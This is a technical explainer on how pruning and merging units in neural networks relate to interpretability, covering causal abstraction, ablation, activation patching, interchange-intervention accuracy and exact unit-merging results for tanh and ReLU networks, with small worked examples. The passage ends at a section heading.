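# Pruning and the causal structure of neural networks: what removing or merging units preserves, and what it can show about mechanisms

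## Units, pruning and interventions inside a network

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network, usually to make it smaller or faster. A network that has lost half its weights can often give nearly the same answers, which is useful to engineers but puzzling to anyone who wants to know how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network carries out, also remove parts to learn what they do. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, argues that the two groups perform much the same operation and differ mainly in how they judge the result. Engineers check the smaller network's performance on a task, while interpretability researchers want it to respond as the original does when someone changes a value inside it.

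### What there is to remove

A neural network consists of layers of units. An ordinary unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, and the activations then vary with the input.

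Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers for each one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector, as it passes from layer to layer, the residual stream. Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers take turns adding to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer contains ordinary neurons and processes each token separately. The stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each head or neuron therefore contributes one term to the sum, and deleting it removes that term. The deletion also changes what later layers add, because they take the altered sum as their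 input.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, attention heads or the channels of an image network, and leaves a smaller network of the usual kind. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps the network's shape. At the same sparsity (the share of weights or units removed), finer-grained pruning preserves more of the network's performance but speeds it up less (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Small LLMs*). Structured pruning also lets one ask what a particular unit did, because that unit is gone, whereas after unstructured pruning every unit may still be there, each computing something slightly different from before.

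### How a pruning method chooses

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) pruned the image classifier AlexNet this way and then retrained it, cutting it from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. The same method does badly on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that the language model OPT-175B kept its accuracy only when up to 10% of its weights were removed, and that its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

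A weight's effect depends on the typical size of its input as well as its own size. Suppose a unit computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights 0.5 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.5, even if $x_1$ is typically around 100 and $x_2$ around 1, in which case the removed weight was contributing about 50 and the other about 1. Large language models do have a few internal coordinates about 100 times larger than the rest, which led Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) to propose Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input over a small calibration sample, $|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$, and removes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output. SparseGPT scores a weight by the error its removal would cause in the layer's output after the best adjustment of the remaining weights, $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$, where the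 matrix $H$ records how the layer's inputs vary together. It then adjusts later weights to compensate for the removal.

Sun and colleagues compared three methods of removing half the weights from a language model without retraining it. LLaMA-7B's mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 lost essentially no accuracy with Wanda or SparseGPT.

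Wanda and SparseGPT both try to keep each layer's output close to what it was before pruning, but how well they do this doesn't reliably indicate the quality of the whole model. In *QK-Wanda*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) modified Wanda for the weights that determine which tokens an attention head draws on. At 50% sparsity, they cut the reconstruction error there by 60% on average, but the gain in final performance varied from model to model.

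### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, three hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.2\,x_1 + 1)$$
$$y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 - 1.5$$

The answer is "yes" if $y$ is above zero. A forward pass works through the equations in order. On the input (1, 1), the hidden units are 2, 1 and 1.2, so $y = 2 - 2 + 1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$ and the answer is "no". Over all four inputs, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of the two values is 1, because $h_1$ counts the ones, and $h_2$ becomes active only when there are two of them and cancels the count. The third unit hardly varies, so it is the obvious one to delete.

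| Input | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Original $y$ | $y$ with $h_3$ set to 0 | $y$ with $h_3$ set to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1, 1.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Setting $h_3$ to zero turns every answer into "no", because the output depends on a contribution of about 1 from it. Setting it to its average, 1.1, keeps all four answers. Removing the unit and adding 1.1 to the output's bias, which becomes −0.4, has the same effect. Each output still moves by 0.1, so the smaller network gives the same answers but computes a slightly different function.

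Unstructured pruning can fall into the same trap. The smallest nonzero weight here is the 0.2, so magnitude pruning removes it first. That does no harm, and it leaves $h_3$ with no inputs. Han and colleagues advise that neurons without inputs "may be safely pruned", but this holds only if the neuron's constant output is zero or moves into the next layer's bias. In this network the constant is 1, and dropping the unit ruins the answers. (Retraining, which they also did, would probably repair the damage.)

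### The network as a causal model

These equations also form a causal model. A deterministic structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from those of other variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call these rules mechanisms in *Causal Abstraction*. In a trained network, the variables are the activations and the rules are the steps of the forward pass. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, the intervention usually written $do(h_2 := 0)$ fixes $h_2$ at 0 regardless of the inputs, and everything downstream is computed with that value. On the input (1, 1), this gives $y = 2 - 0 + 1.2 - 1.5 = 1.7$, which changes the output from "no" to "yes".

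Setting $h_3$ to 0 or 1.1 was the same kind of intervention, applied to every input. Researchers call an intervention that simulates deletion an ablation, and the table shows how much the result can depend on the value they choose.

Asiaee is explicit that the causal model describes a computation and does not imply that the network has captured causes in the world. Causal claims about that computation have an unusually good basis because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and set a network's activations exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

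The interesting value to insert often comes from another run. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) describes activation patching as beginning with two forward passes, one on the actual input and one on a selectively corrupted version. The experimenter then copies an activation from one run into a further run on the other input and checks how the output changes. In the small network, copying $h_2$ from the run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) flips the answer, but copying $h_1$ or $h_3$ doesn't.

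Repeating this over many components is one way to look for a circuit. Usage varies, but *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines a circuit in the common way, as the path through a model's heads and MLP layers that computes some behaviour. The circuit for the small network's task would be $h_1$ and $h_2$, with a constant replacing $h_3$, so looking for a circuit is quite close to pruning.

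Units may be the wrong parts to look at, however. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents some property of the input, and it need not line up with any single neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature, and that attention heads do too. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three directions in a plane must interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm if the three properties they represent seldom occur together. Dimensions are scarce in a transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as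 the residual stream has dimensions.

Researchers try to separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train to rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope that each entry will match one feature. If features do overlap, removing one neuron slightly damages many of them, so pruning units never keeps or removes a feature cleanly.

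### Three questions about a pruned network

A pruned network can score as well as the original and still give different answers, because the two can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

It is harder to tell whether the pruned network reaches its answers in the same way. Compare the small network after the removal of $h_3$, which is $y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.4$, with this one:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y = g_1 + g_2 - 0.4$$

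On all four inputs the two give exactly the same output. Yet one counts the ones and cancels the count at two, while the other looks for a difference between the inputs. An intervention tells them apart at once: on (1, 1), setting the second hidden unit to zero raises the first network's output to 1.6 and leaves the other's at −0.4. (Causal abstraction is the theory that makes such comparisons precise.)

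Retraining a pruned network may replace its original computation, because the remaining weights can change to reach a different solution. Xu and colleagues removed about 81% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter language model and retrained the rest. The retrained model did about as well as a network of the same shape trained on the same data from random weights. This gives little reason to assume that the original computation survived, though it doesn't prove that it was lost.

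A unit or weight may survive pruning without being meaningful. For example, anyone who tested the third unit of the small network by setting it to zero would keep it as indispensable, though it carries almost no information about the input.

### Early hopes for trimming

Researchers were already proposing in the 1980s that trimming a network would help people understand it. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky complained that when one looks inside a network "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, with 1 for normal and 0 for removed, and estimated the relevance from the slope of the error at 1. They trained the network, removed the least relevant unit,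 retrained and repeated. They thought that someone trying to understand a network might prefer a simple one that was right 95% of the time to a complex one that was always right.

Their examples already show many of the difficulties that came up later. In one, the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. Training produced one hidden unit for the rule and one for the exception, with average relevances of 1.49 and 0.17. Trimming would remove the exception unit first and leave a network that is right on 15 of the 16 cases, even though that unit had a clear meaning and simply mattered less often. The ranking also depended on the measure of error, and with squared error the exception unit ranked slightly higher than the rule unit.

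In another example, the network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, although either of two pairs of features was enough. In all 100 runs, trimming left one of those two pairs, which random removal would have done 9.5% of the time. Mozer and Smolensky counted this as a success, and trimming did find a minimal description of the category. However, the untrimmed network had used nearly all seven features, so the trimmed network's rule was a poor account of how the original network told the trains apart.

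Le Cun, Denker and Solla had more practical aims in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989). They wanted networks to generalize better, need fewer training examples and be faster. They scored each weight by $h_{kk}u_k^2/2$, where $u_k$ is the weight and $h_{kk}$ measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes, so a small weight can outrank a large one. The formula assumes that training has converged, that the error is roughly quadratic and that the effects of separate deletions add up. On a digit recognizer with 2,578 parameters, its predictions held for about the first 800 deletions. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could remove about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance.

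Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for interactions between weights and reported that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights. They still listed rule extraction among the things pruning might "in some cases" make possible. SparseGPT, which was built for compression, extends their method. Wanda, also built for compression, resembles Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron at a time, according to its authors.

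## What it means for two networks to share a mechanism

A pruned network should at least be as accurate as the original. Suppose the task is again to output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network that outputs "yes" whenever at least one input is 1 is wrong only on (1, 1), and a network that outputs "yes" unless both inputs are 1 is wrong only on (0, 0). Both are 75% accurate, but they disagree on two of the four possible input pairs.

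Requiring equal outputs on a dataset rules this out. The two small networks compared earlier, $y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.4$ and $y = g_1 + g_2 - 0.4$, have equal outputs on inputs of 0 and 1 but can differ on fractional inputs. On (0.5, 0.5), the first outputs 0.6 and the second outputs −0.4. No dataset of zeros and ones could reveal this difference, and any test set for a language model leaves out nearly all possible texts.

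Two networks can give equal outputs on every possible input and still compute them differently. Suppose one network computes $h = 2x$ and then $y = x + h$. A second network also computes $h = 2x$ but never uses it, and computes $y = 3x$ directly from the input. Their outputs are always equal, but setting $h$ to 0 when $x$ is 2 lowers the first network's output from 6 to 2 and leaves the second's at 6. The most demanding test is therefore whether two networks respond alike to interventions on the variables they both have.

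This last test can mislead, because two networks can store the same quantity on different scales. Asiaee points out that multiplying a ReLU unit's output by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Setting the unit to 1 then has different effects in the original and rescaled networks, though few people would say that the two work differently. A fair comparison therefore needs a translation between the two networks' internal states, and the theory of causal abstraction is largely about the conditions such a translation must satisfy.

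### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues start with a detailed causal model $L$, such as a trained network, and a simpler one, $H$, such as an algorithm that someone suspects the network of using. An alignment assigns each variable of $H$ its own group of variables in $L$, along with a function that turns the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. It ignores any variables of $L$ that belong to no group. The alignment yields a map $\tau$, which translates complete states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$, which translates interventions. $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

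$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network under the intervention, and Solve gives the resulting values of all its variables. Intervening and abstracting must commute, meaning that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the simple model under it.

The equation alone would allow much looser translations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't show where in the detailed model each high-level variable is, so the groups are needed to specify the location. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a network's input–output pairs as a causal model with two variables, which abstracts the network. Equality of function is therefore a very weak case of causal abstraction,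 because the alignment ignores everything between input and output.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations. Marginalization removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. A variable merge joins several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values. A value merge treats several values of a variable as one.

Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

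$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$
$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$$

For inputs $x_1 = 7$ and $x_2 = 2$, the hidden units $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have values 5, 0 and 9, so $z = 7$. Marginalizing $y_3$ gives $z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. A variable merge then combines $y_1$ and $y_2$ into a pair, and a value merge reduces that pair to a single bit indicating whether the first number is larger. The result is a readable algorithm that outputs $x_1$ if the bit is 1 and $x_2$ otherwise.

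Without interventions, this algorithm gives the right output for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present each step as an abstraction of the one before. Strictly, though, the last step breaks the commuting condition. If the network runs on 3 and 4 with the pair (5, 0) inserted from its run on 7 and 2, it outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 0 + 3 + 4) = 6$. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets the bit to 1, and the algorithm outputs 3. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference, whereas the bit records only which number is larger.

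A value merge is safe when the rest of the network treats the merged values alike. In the network with $g_1$ and $g_2$, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lead to an output of 0.6, and (0, 0) leads to −0.4. One can therefore replace the pair by a variable $D$, meaning "the inputs differ", and let the answer be "yes" when $D$ is 1. The same simple model also abstracts the network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, if $D$ is 1 for the pair (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0) and (2, 1). At this level the two networks share a mechanism. They stop sharing it in a finer model that keeps $h_2$ as a variable of its own, so the question of whether two networks work in the same way has no answer until someone says at what level of detail. (The coarse model isn't much of an explanation either, since $D$ is just the answer under another name.)

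### Marginalizing a unit and fixing it

Marginalization and ablation are easy to confuse because both remove a variable from a model. In the earlier example, $h = 2x$ and $y = x + h$. If $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 equally often, the mean of $h$ is 4. Marginalizing $h$ substitutes $2x$ for $h$ in the rule for $y$, giving $y = x + 2x = 3x$. Ablating $h$ to its mean substitutes 4 instead, giving $y = x + 4$.

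| $x$ | Original $y$ | $y$ with $h$ marginalized | $y$ with $h$ fixed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

In the original network, raising $x$ by 1 adds 1 to $y$ directly and 2 through $h$. Marginalizing out $h$ preserves the total effect of 3. Fixing $h$ removes the effect through $h$ and leaves only the direct effect of 1.

Ordinary performance checks can easily miss this. The average output is 6 in all three columns, and if the network answers "yes" when $y$ is above 5.5, the answers also agree in every row. The model with $h$ fixed exactly describes the network under the intervention $do(h := 4)$, but not the network as it normally runs. The two operations coincide only when $h$ is already constant. That is why removing the nearly constant third unit in the earlier example did so little damage once its average went into the bias.

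Marginalization has a price too, which is every question about intervening on $h$. In the original network, setting $h$ to 0 when $x$ is 2 gives $y = 2$, and setting it to 10 gives $y = 12$. The model $y = 3x$ has no variable on which to perform either intervention, so $\omega$ can't translate them and the commuting condition doesn't cover them. The same model also results from marginalizing $h$ in quite different networks:

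- $h = 3x$ and $y = h$, where all the influence of $x$ passes through $h$;
- $h = 2x$ and $y = 3x$, where none of it does;
- $h = -5x$ and $y = 8x + h$, where $h$ works against the direct route.

The marginalized model alone doesn't show whether $h$ carried the computation, counteracted it or had no part in it. It does accurately describe how $y$ depends on $x$, which is enough for some purposes.

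Marginalization also doesn't by itself reduce the computation a network needs. In a network without loops, we can always marginalize out a unit by substituting its rule into the rules of the units that use it, but if the unit applies a ReLU, the ReLU remains inside a longer formula. In the network that finds the larger number, $y_3$ left no ReLU behind only because its input was the sum of two positive numbers, which its ReLU never changed. To save computation, a pruning method usually has to find a simpler rule that is equal or close to the one it removes.

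### Approximate and partial abstraction

Trained networks rarely satisfy the commuting condition exactly, so researchers measure how closely they satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction requires choosing a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean, that combines the similarities into one number. Beckers and others had earlier proposed using the largest discrepancy, which is stricter because a rare intervention on which the models differ badly can have little effect on the mean.

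Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the most common of these measures. It applies activation patching to both models, running each on a base input while setting one internal variable to the value it takes on a source input. IIA is the fraction of these swaps after which the two models give the same answer. Because every inserted value comes from a run on a real input, it is clear what the value should represent. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

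The two measures differ for the network $y = x + h$ and its twin that ignores $h$. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold of 5.5, the two networks always give the same answer. After the swap, the first network outputs the base plus twice the source, and the second outputs three times the base. Their answers then agree on six of the nine pairs of base and source, for an IIA of 67%. Three of those six had to agree because their base and source are the same.

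Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a simple model that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be entirely misleading. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which the simple model passed every swap, so a single failed swap counted as total failure. Pîslar and colleagues instead let different simple models describe the network on different inputs.

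They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then examined what each layer represented. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only their total remained. The change between those layers wasn't clean, and no informative description of them fitted all the inputs. A description in which the first two numbers had already been added fitted better than one with any other pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

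The model that includes only the computed total scored perfectly at every layer. Like $D$ above, it does not specify how the network reached the answer, so the test cannot refute it. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, measured by IIA, and strength, the share of inputs to which they can assign a model that does specify how the answer is computed. A second task, evaluating short logical expressions, had 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, single models covered at most half of the inputs, and combinations of models covered 75% in one case and 88% in another.

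Some of that gain was to be expected, because their procedure assigns inputs to models based on which swaps succeed, and having more models gives it more options. When Pîslar and colleagues loosened the standard to require only 80% of swaps to succeed, each model on its own covered all 64 inputs. A description can therefore have an IIA of 80% even if it holds strictly on no more than half of the cases.

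### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

All of this assumes that we know which parts of the network to swap, but a concept may be spread over several units. Suppose a network represents two properties $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, in the units $u = p - q$ and $v = p + q$, and outputs $(u + v)/2$, which equals $p$. Take a base input with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and a source with both at 0. Copying only $u$ from the source gives an output of 0.5, which isn't a possible value of $p$. To swap $p$ without changing $q$, we have to convert $u$ and $v$ into $p$ and $q$, replace $p$, and convert back. Apart from scale, this conversion is a rotation by 45 degrees.

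In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps in the new coordinates make the network output what the proposed algorithm would. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case that required a rotation. The task was to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that each pair contains two equal objects or each contains two unequal ones. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of individual neurons that matched this algorithm, but it fitted after they rotated the hidden layer.

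However, the search trains the map on what IIA measures, so a flexible enough map can be trained to score well. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and no two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. For each layer and each output, some pattern of activations in that layer must produce that output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The map can then work as a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can assign to that pattern whatever value the algorithm gives that input. After a swap, the map can convert the result back to a pattern that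 produces the required output.

The experiments go further than the theorem, because they find maps that fit the algorithm to networks that can't do the task. On the problem of matching pairs, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% with the most complex map. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the model has to supply "Juana". Their maps reached an IIA of 100% with randomly initialized models. One model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage, including the start. We can learn almost nothing about a network from a high IIA with a map like this, because the map itself can supply the algorithm.

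The maps worked on held-out examples, but IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. They conclude that generalization should be central to such analyses. They also suggest using only linear maps where there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant concepts linearly. Linear maps followed the network's progress in training more closely, although their IIA sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy, which suggests that they too were learning some of the task.

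In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. Even a contorted map gives real control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, relative to the class of maps allowed. But a contorted map usually fails to give a good explanation, which should predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. This seems right, but it means that much of the evidence has to come from tests on unfamiliar inputs rather than from IIA on familiar ones.

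### What restricting the map costs

Limiting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables, but the test can still find influence where there is none. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 for sentences with a masculine subject and 1 for those with a feminine subject, and the rest of the model doesn't use it. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Gender doesn't influence the verb, but a linear map that combines this direction with the neuron's can make it appear to.

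Let $a$ be the unused gender neuron and $b$ the verb direction, where the verb is plural when $b$ is above 0. Suppose $b$ is −0.5 in two sentences with singular subjects, one masculine and one feminine. Swapping the diagonal coordinate $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ from the feminine sentence into the masculine one, then converting back, adds 1 to both $a$ and $b$. This raises $b$ to 0.5 and makes the verb plural, although $b$ was the same in both sentences. Deleting the gender neuron from the original model would change nothing, so the swap and the deletion lead to opposite conclusions about whether the neuron matters.

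Something similar happens in a real model. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, plausibly by representing whether to carry a one. Rotations failed to locate such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps changed the tens digit as they should. Yet when Sutter and colleagues deleted that subspace, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. Inside the subspace, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction changed the output. This is good evidence that the map had joined two unrelated directions, though not proof, since later components can compensate for a deletion. Under stricter assumptions, the paper proves a similar result for rotations.

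The most cautious reply is to fix the map between the two networks in advance rather than fit it. Asiaee does this by mapping each unit kept after pruning to itself. This suits a network pruned without retraining, because its remaining units are the same as before. It also rules out a match found only by searching through many possible maps.

A fixed map between units can mislead when a concept is spread over many units. The network that stores $u$ and $v$ represents the same two properties as one that stores $p$ and $q$ in separate units and outputs $p$. The two networks compute the same function, and after the right rotation they respond identically to every swap. Compared unit by unit, however, they fail the test, because with the base and source used above, copying the first unit gives 0.5 in one network and 0 in the other. Retraining after pruning could easily produce a change of this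 kind. With a fixed map, we would then mistake a new arrangement of the old mechanism for a new mechanism, while with a fitted map we might find the old mechanism whether or not it had survived.

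## Removing and merging units without changing what the network computes

The mildest kind of pruning leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every possible input, so any change it makes to the mechanism must be entirely inside the network.

### Exact removal in a tanh network

Take a network with one input $x$ and one layer of hidden units. Each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

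$$f(x) = d + \sum_i a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i)$$

Unit $i$ has incoming weight $b_i$, bias $c_i$ and outgoing weight $a_i$, and the output has bias $d$. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives four conditions under which unit $i$ can be removed, with the adjustment that keeps the network's function $f$ the same.

| Condition | Adjustment when unit $i$ goes |
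|---|---|
| $a_i = 0$ | none |
| $b_i = 0$ | $d$ becomes $d + a_i\tanh(c_i)$ |
| $b_i = b_j$ and $c_i = c_j$ | $a_j$ becomes $a_j + a_i$ |
| $b_i = -b_j$ and $c_i = -c_j$ | $a_j$ becomes $a_j - a_i$ |

A unit with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the output. A unit with an incoming weight of zero is constant, so its contribution can be added to the output's bias as before. Two units with the same incoming weight and bias always have equal activations, so one unit can replace both if its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. If one unit's incoming weight and bias are the negatives of the other's, their activations are opposites, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, and the units can be merged by subtracting one outgoing weight from the other. For example, $3\tanh(2x+1) + 5\tanh(-2x-1)$ is the same as $-2\tanh(2x+1)$.

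*Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets* (Sussmann, 1992) proves that if a network of this kind meets none of the four conditions, no smaller network computes the same function. Any other network of the same size that computes it has the same units, though their order may differ and some units may have the signs of all their weights reversed. So two of these networks that compute the same function have the same mechanism, provided neither has redundant units and the functions agree on all real inputs.

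Redundancy can involve more than two units. Adding $2\tanh(2x+1)$ to the example above makes the three units cancel completely, since $3 + 2 - 5 = 0$. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) call such a set a zero group in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Deleting all three units leaves the function unchanged, but deleting only one changes it, so ranking units by deleting them one at a time would rate all three as important.

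### ReLU units and deeper networks

ReLU units are easier to merge in one respect, because the incoming weights and biases of two units need only be proportional, with a positive ratio. This follows from $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which holds for any positive number $s$. If unit $i$'s incoming weights and bias are $s$ times unit $j$'s, we can remove unit $i$ and change unit $j$'s outgoing weight from $a_j$ to $a_j + s\,a_i$. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 3x_2)$ equals $14\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$.

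Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Neuron Merging*, prove that a mixture of the remaining units can be moved outside the ReLU only if each removed unit is a positive multiple of a single remaining unit, or zero. A sum of two remaining units doesn't work because, for example, when $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 2$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2)$ is 1, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is 2.

Reversed signs don't allow a merge either, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ are never active together. They do satisfy $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, and this has an odd consequence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks with the same function:

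$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2 - 1) - 6$$
$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2 + 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 1) - 10$$

On the input (0, 0), both networks output −6, but the three hidden units are all at zero in the upper network and at 2, 1 and 1 in the lower one. Setting any hidden unit to zero on this input therefore has no effect on the upper network but changes the lower one's output. Neither network has a duplicate or an idle unit, so Sussmann's guarantee for tanh doesn't carry over to ReLU. Ramakrishnan proves that, for a single hidden layer, this identity, together with scaling, reordering and the more obvious redundancies, accounts for all the ways two networks can compute the same function. An arbitrarily small change to the weights of any of these networks can also remove such coincidences, leaving a network whose function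 determines everything except the order and scale of its units.

In a network with several hidden layers, searching for removable units one layer at a time will miss some redundancy. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) extends the merging rule to many layers and other nonlinearities, and treats any unit left without inputs as a constant whose value is carried forward through the network. But *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks that have hidden redundancy even though no pair of consecutive layers has any. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as a network with one. Changes within single layers could not turn one into the other, because they never alter the number of layers.

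### Bisimulation

Computer scientists call two states of a system bisimilar if they behave alike at every step, so the two can be treated as one. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts this idea to neurons. A bisimulation divides each layer's neurons into groups whose members have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer, though their individual weights may differ.

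Prabhakar's example has two grouped neurons in one layer, labeled A and B here, and two neurons in the next layer, C and D. The weights from A and B into C are 1 and 3, and those into D are 2 and 2. Both pairs sum to 4, so C and D can also form a group if they match in the other respects. The reduced network (the quotient) has one neuron for each group, and the weight from the A/B neuron to the C/D neuron is 4.

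Induction on the layers proves that the quotient computes the same function. Each network input has its own group, so activations within each group are equal in the input layer. If they are equal in one layer, a neuron in the next layer receives from each group the shared activation times the sum of its weights from that group. Neurons in the same group have the same summed weights, biases and activation functions, so their activations are equal too. The quotient does the same arithmetic once per group instead of once per neuron.

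Prabhakar's algorithm finds the largest possible groups by starting with all of a layer's neurons together and splitting any group whose members can't all be merged. This amounts to merging exact duplicates layer by layer, starting next to the inputs. After A and B are merged, for example, C and D have identical incoming weights. The algorithm can leave units that other rules would remove, such as neurons with opposite or proportional weights and neurons whose output isn't used.

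The proof covers only states in which grouped neurons have equal activations. Intervening on A alone breaks that condition. Raising A by 1 raises the input to C by 1 and to D by 2, so their activations, which were equal for every possible input to the network, now differ.

### What an exact merge does to causal roles

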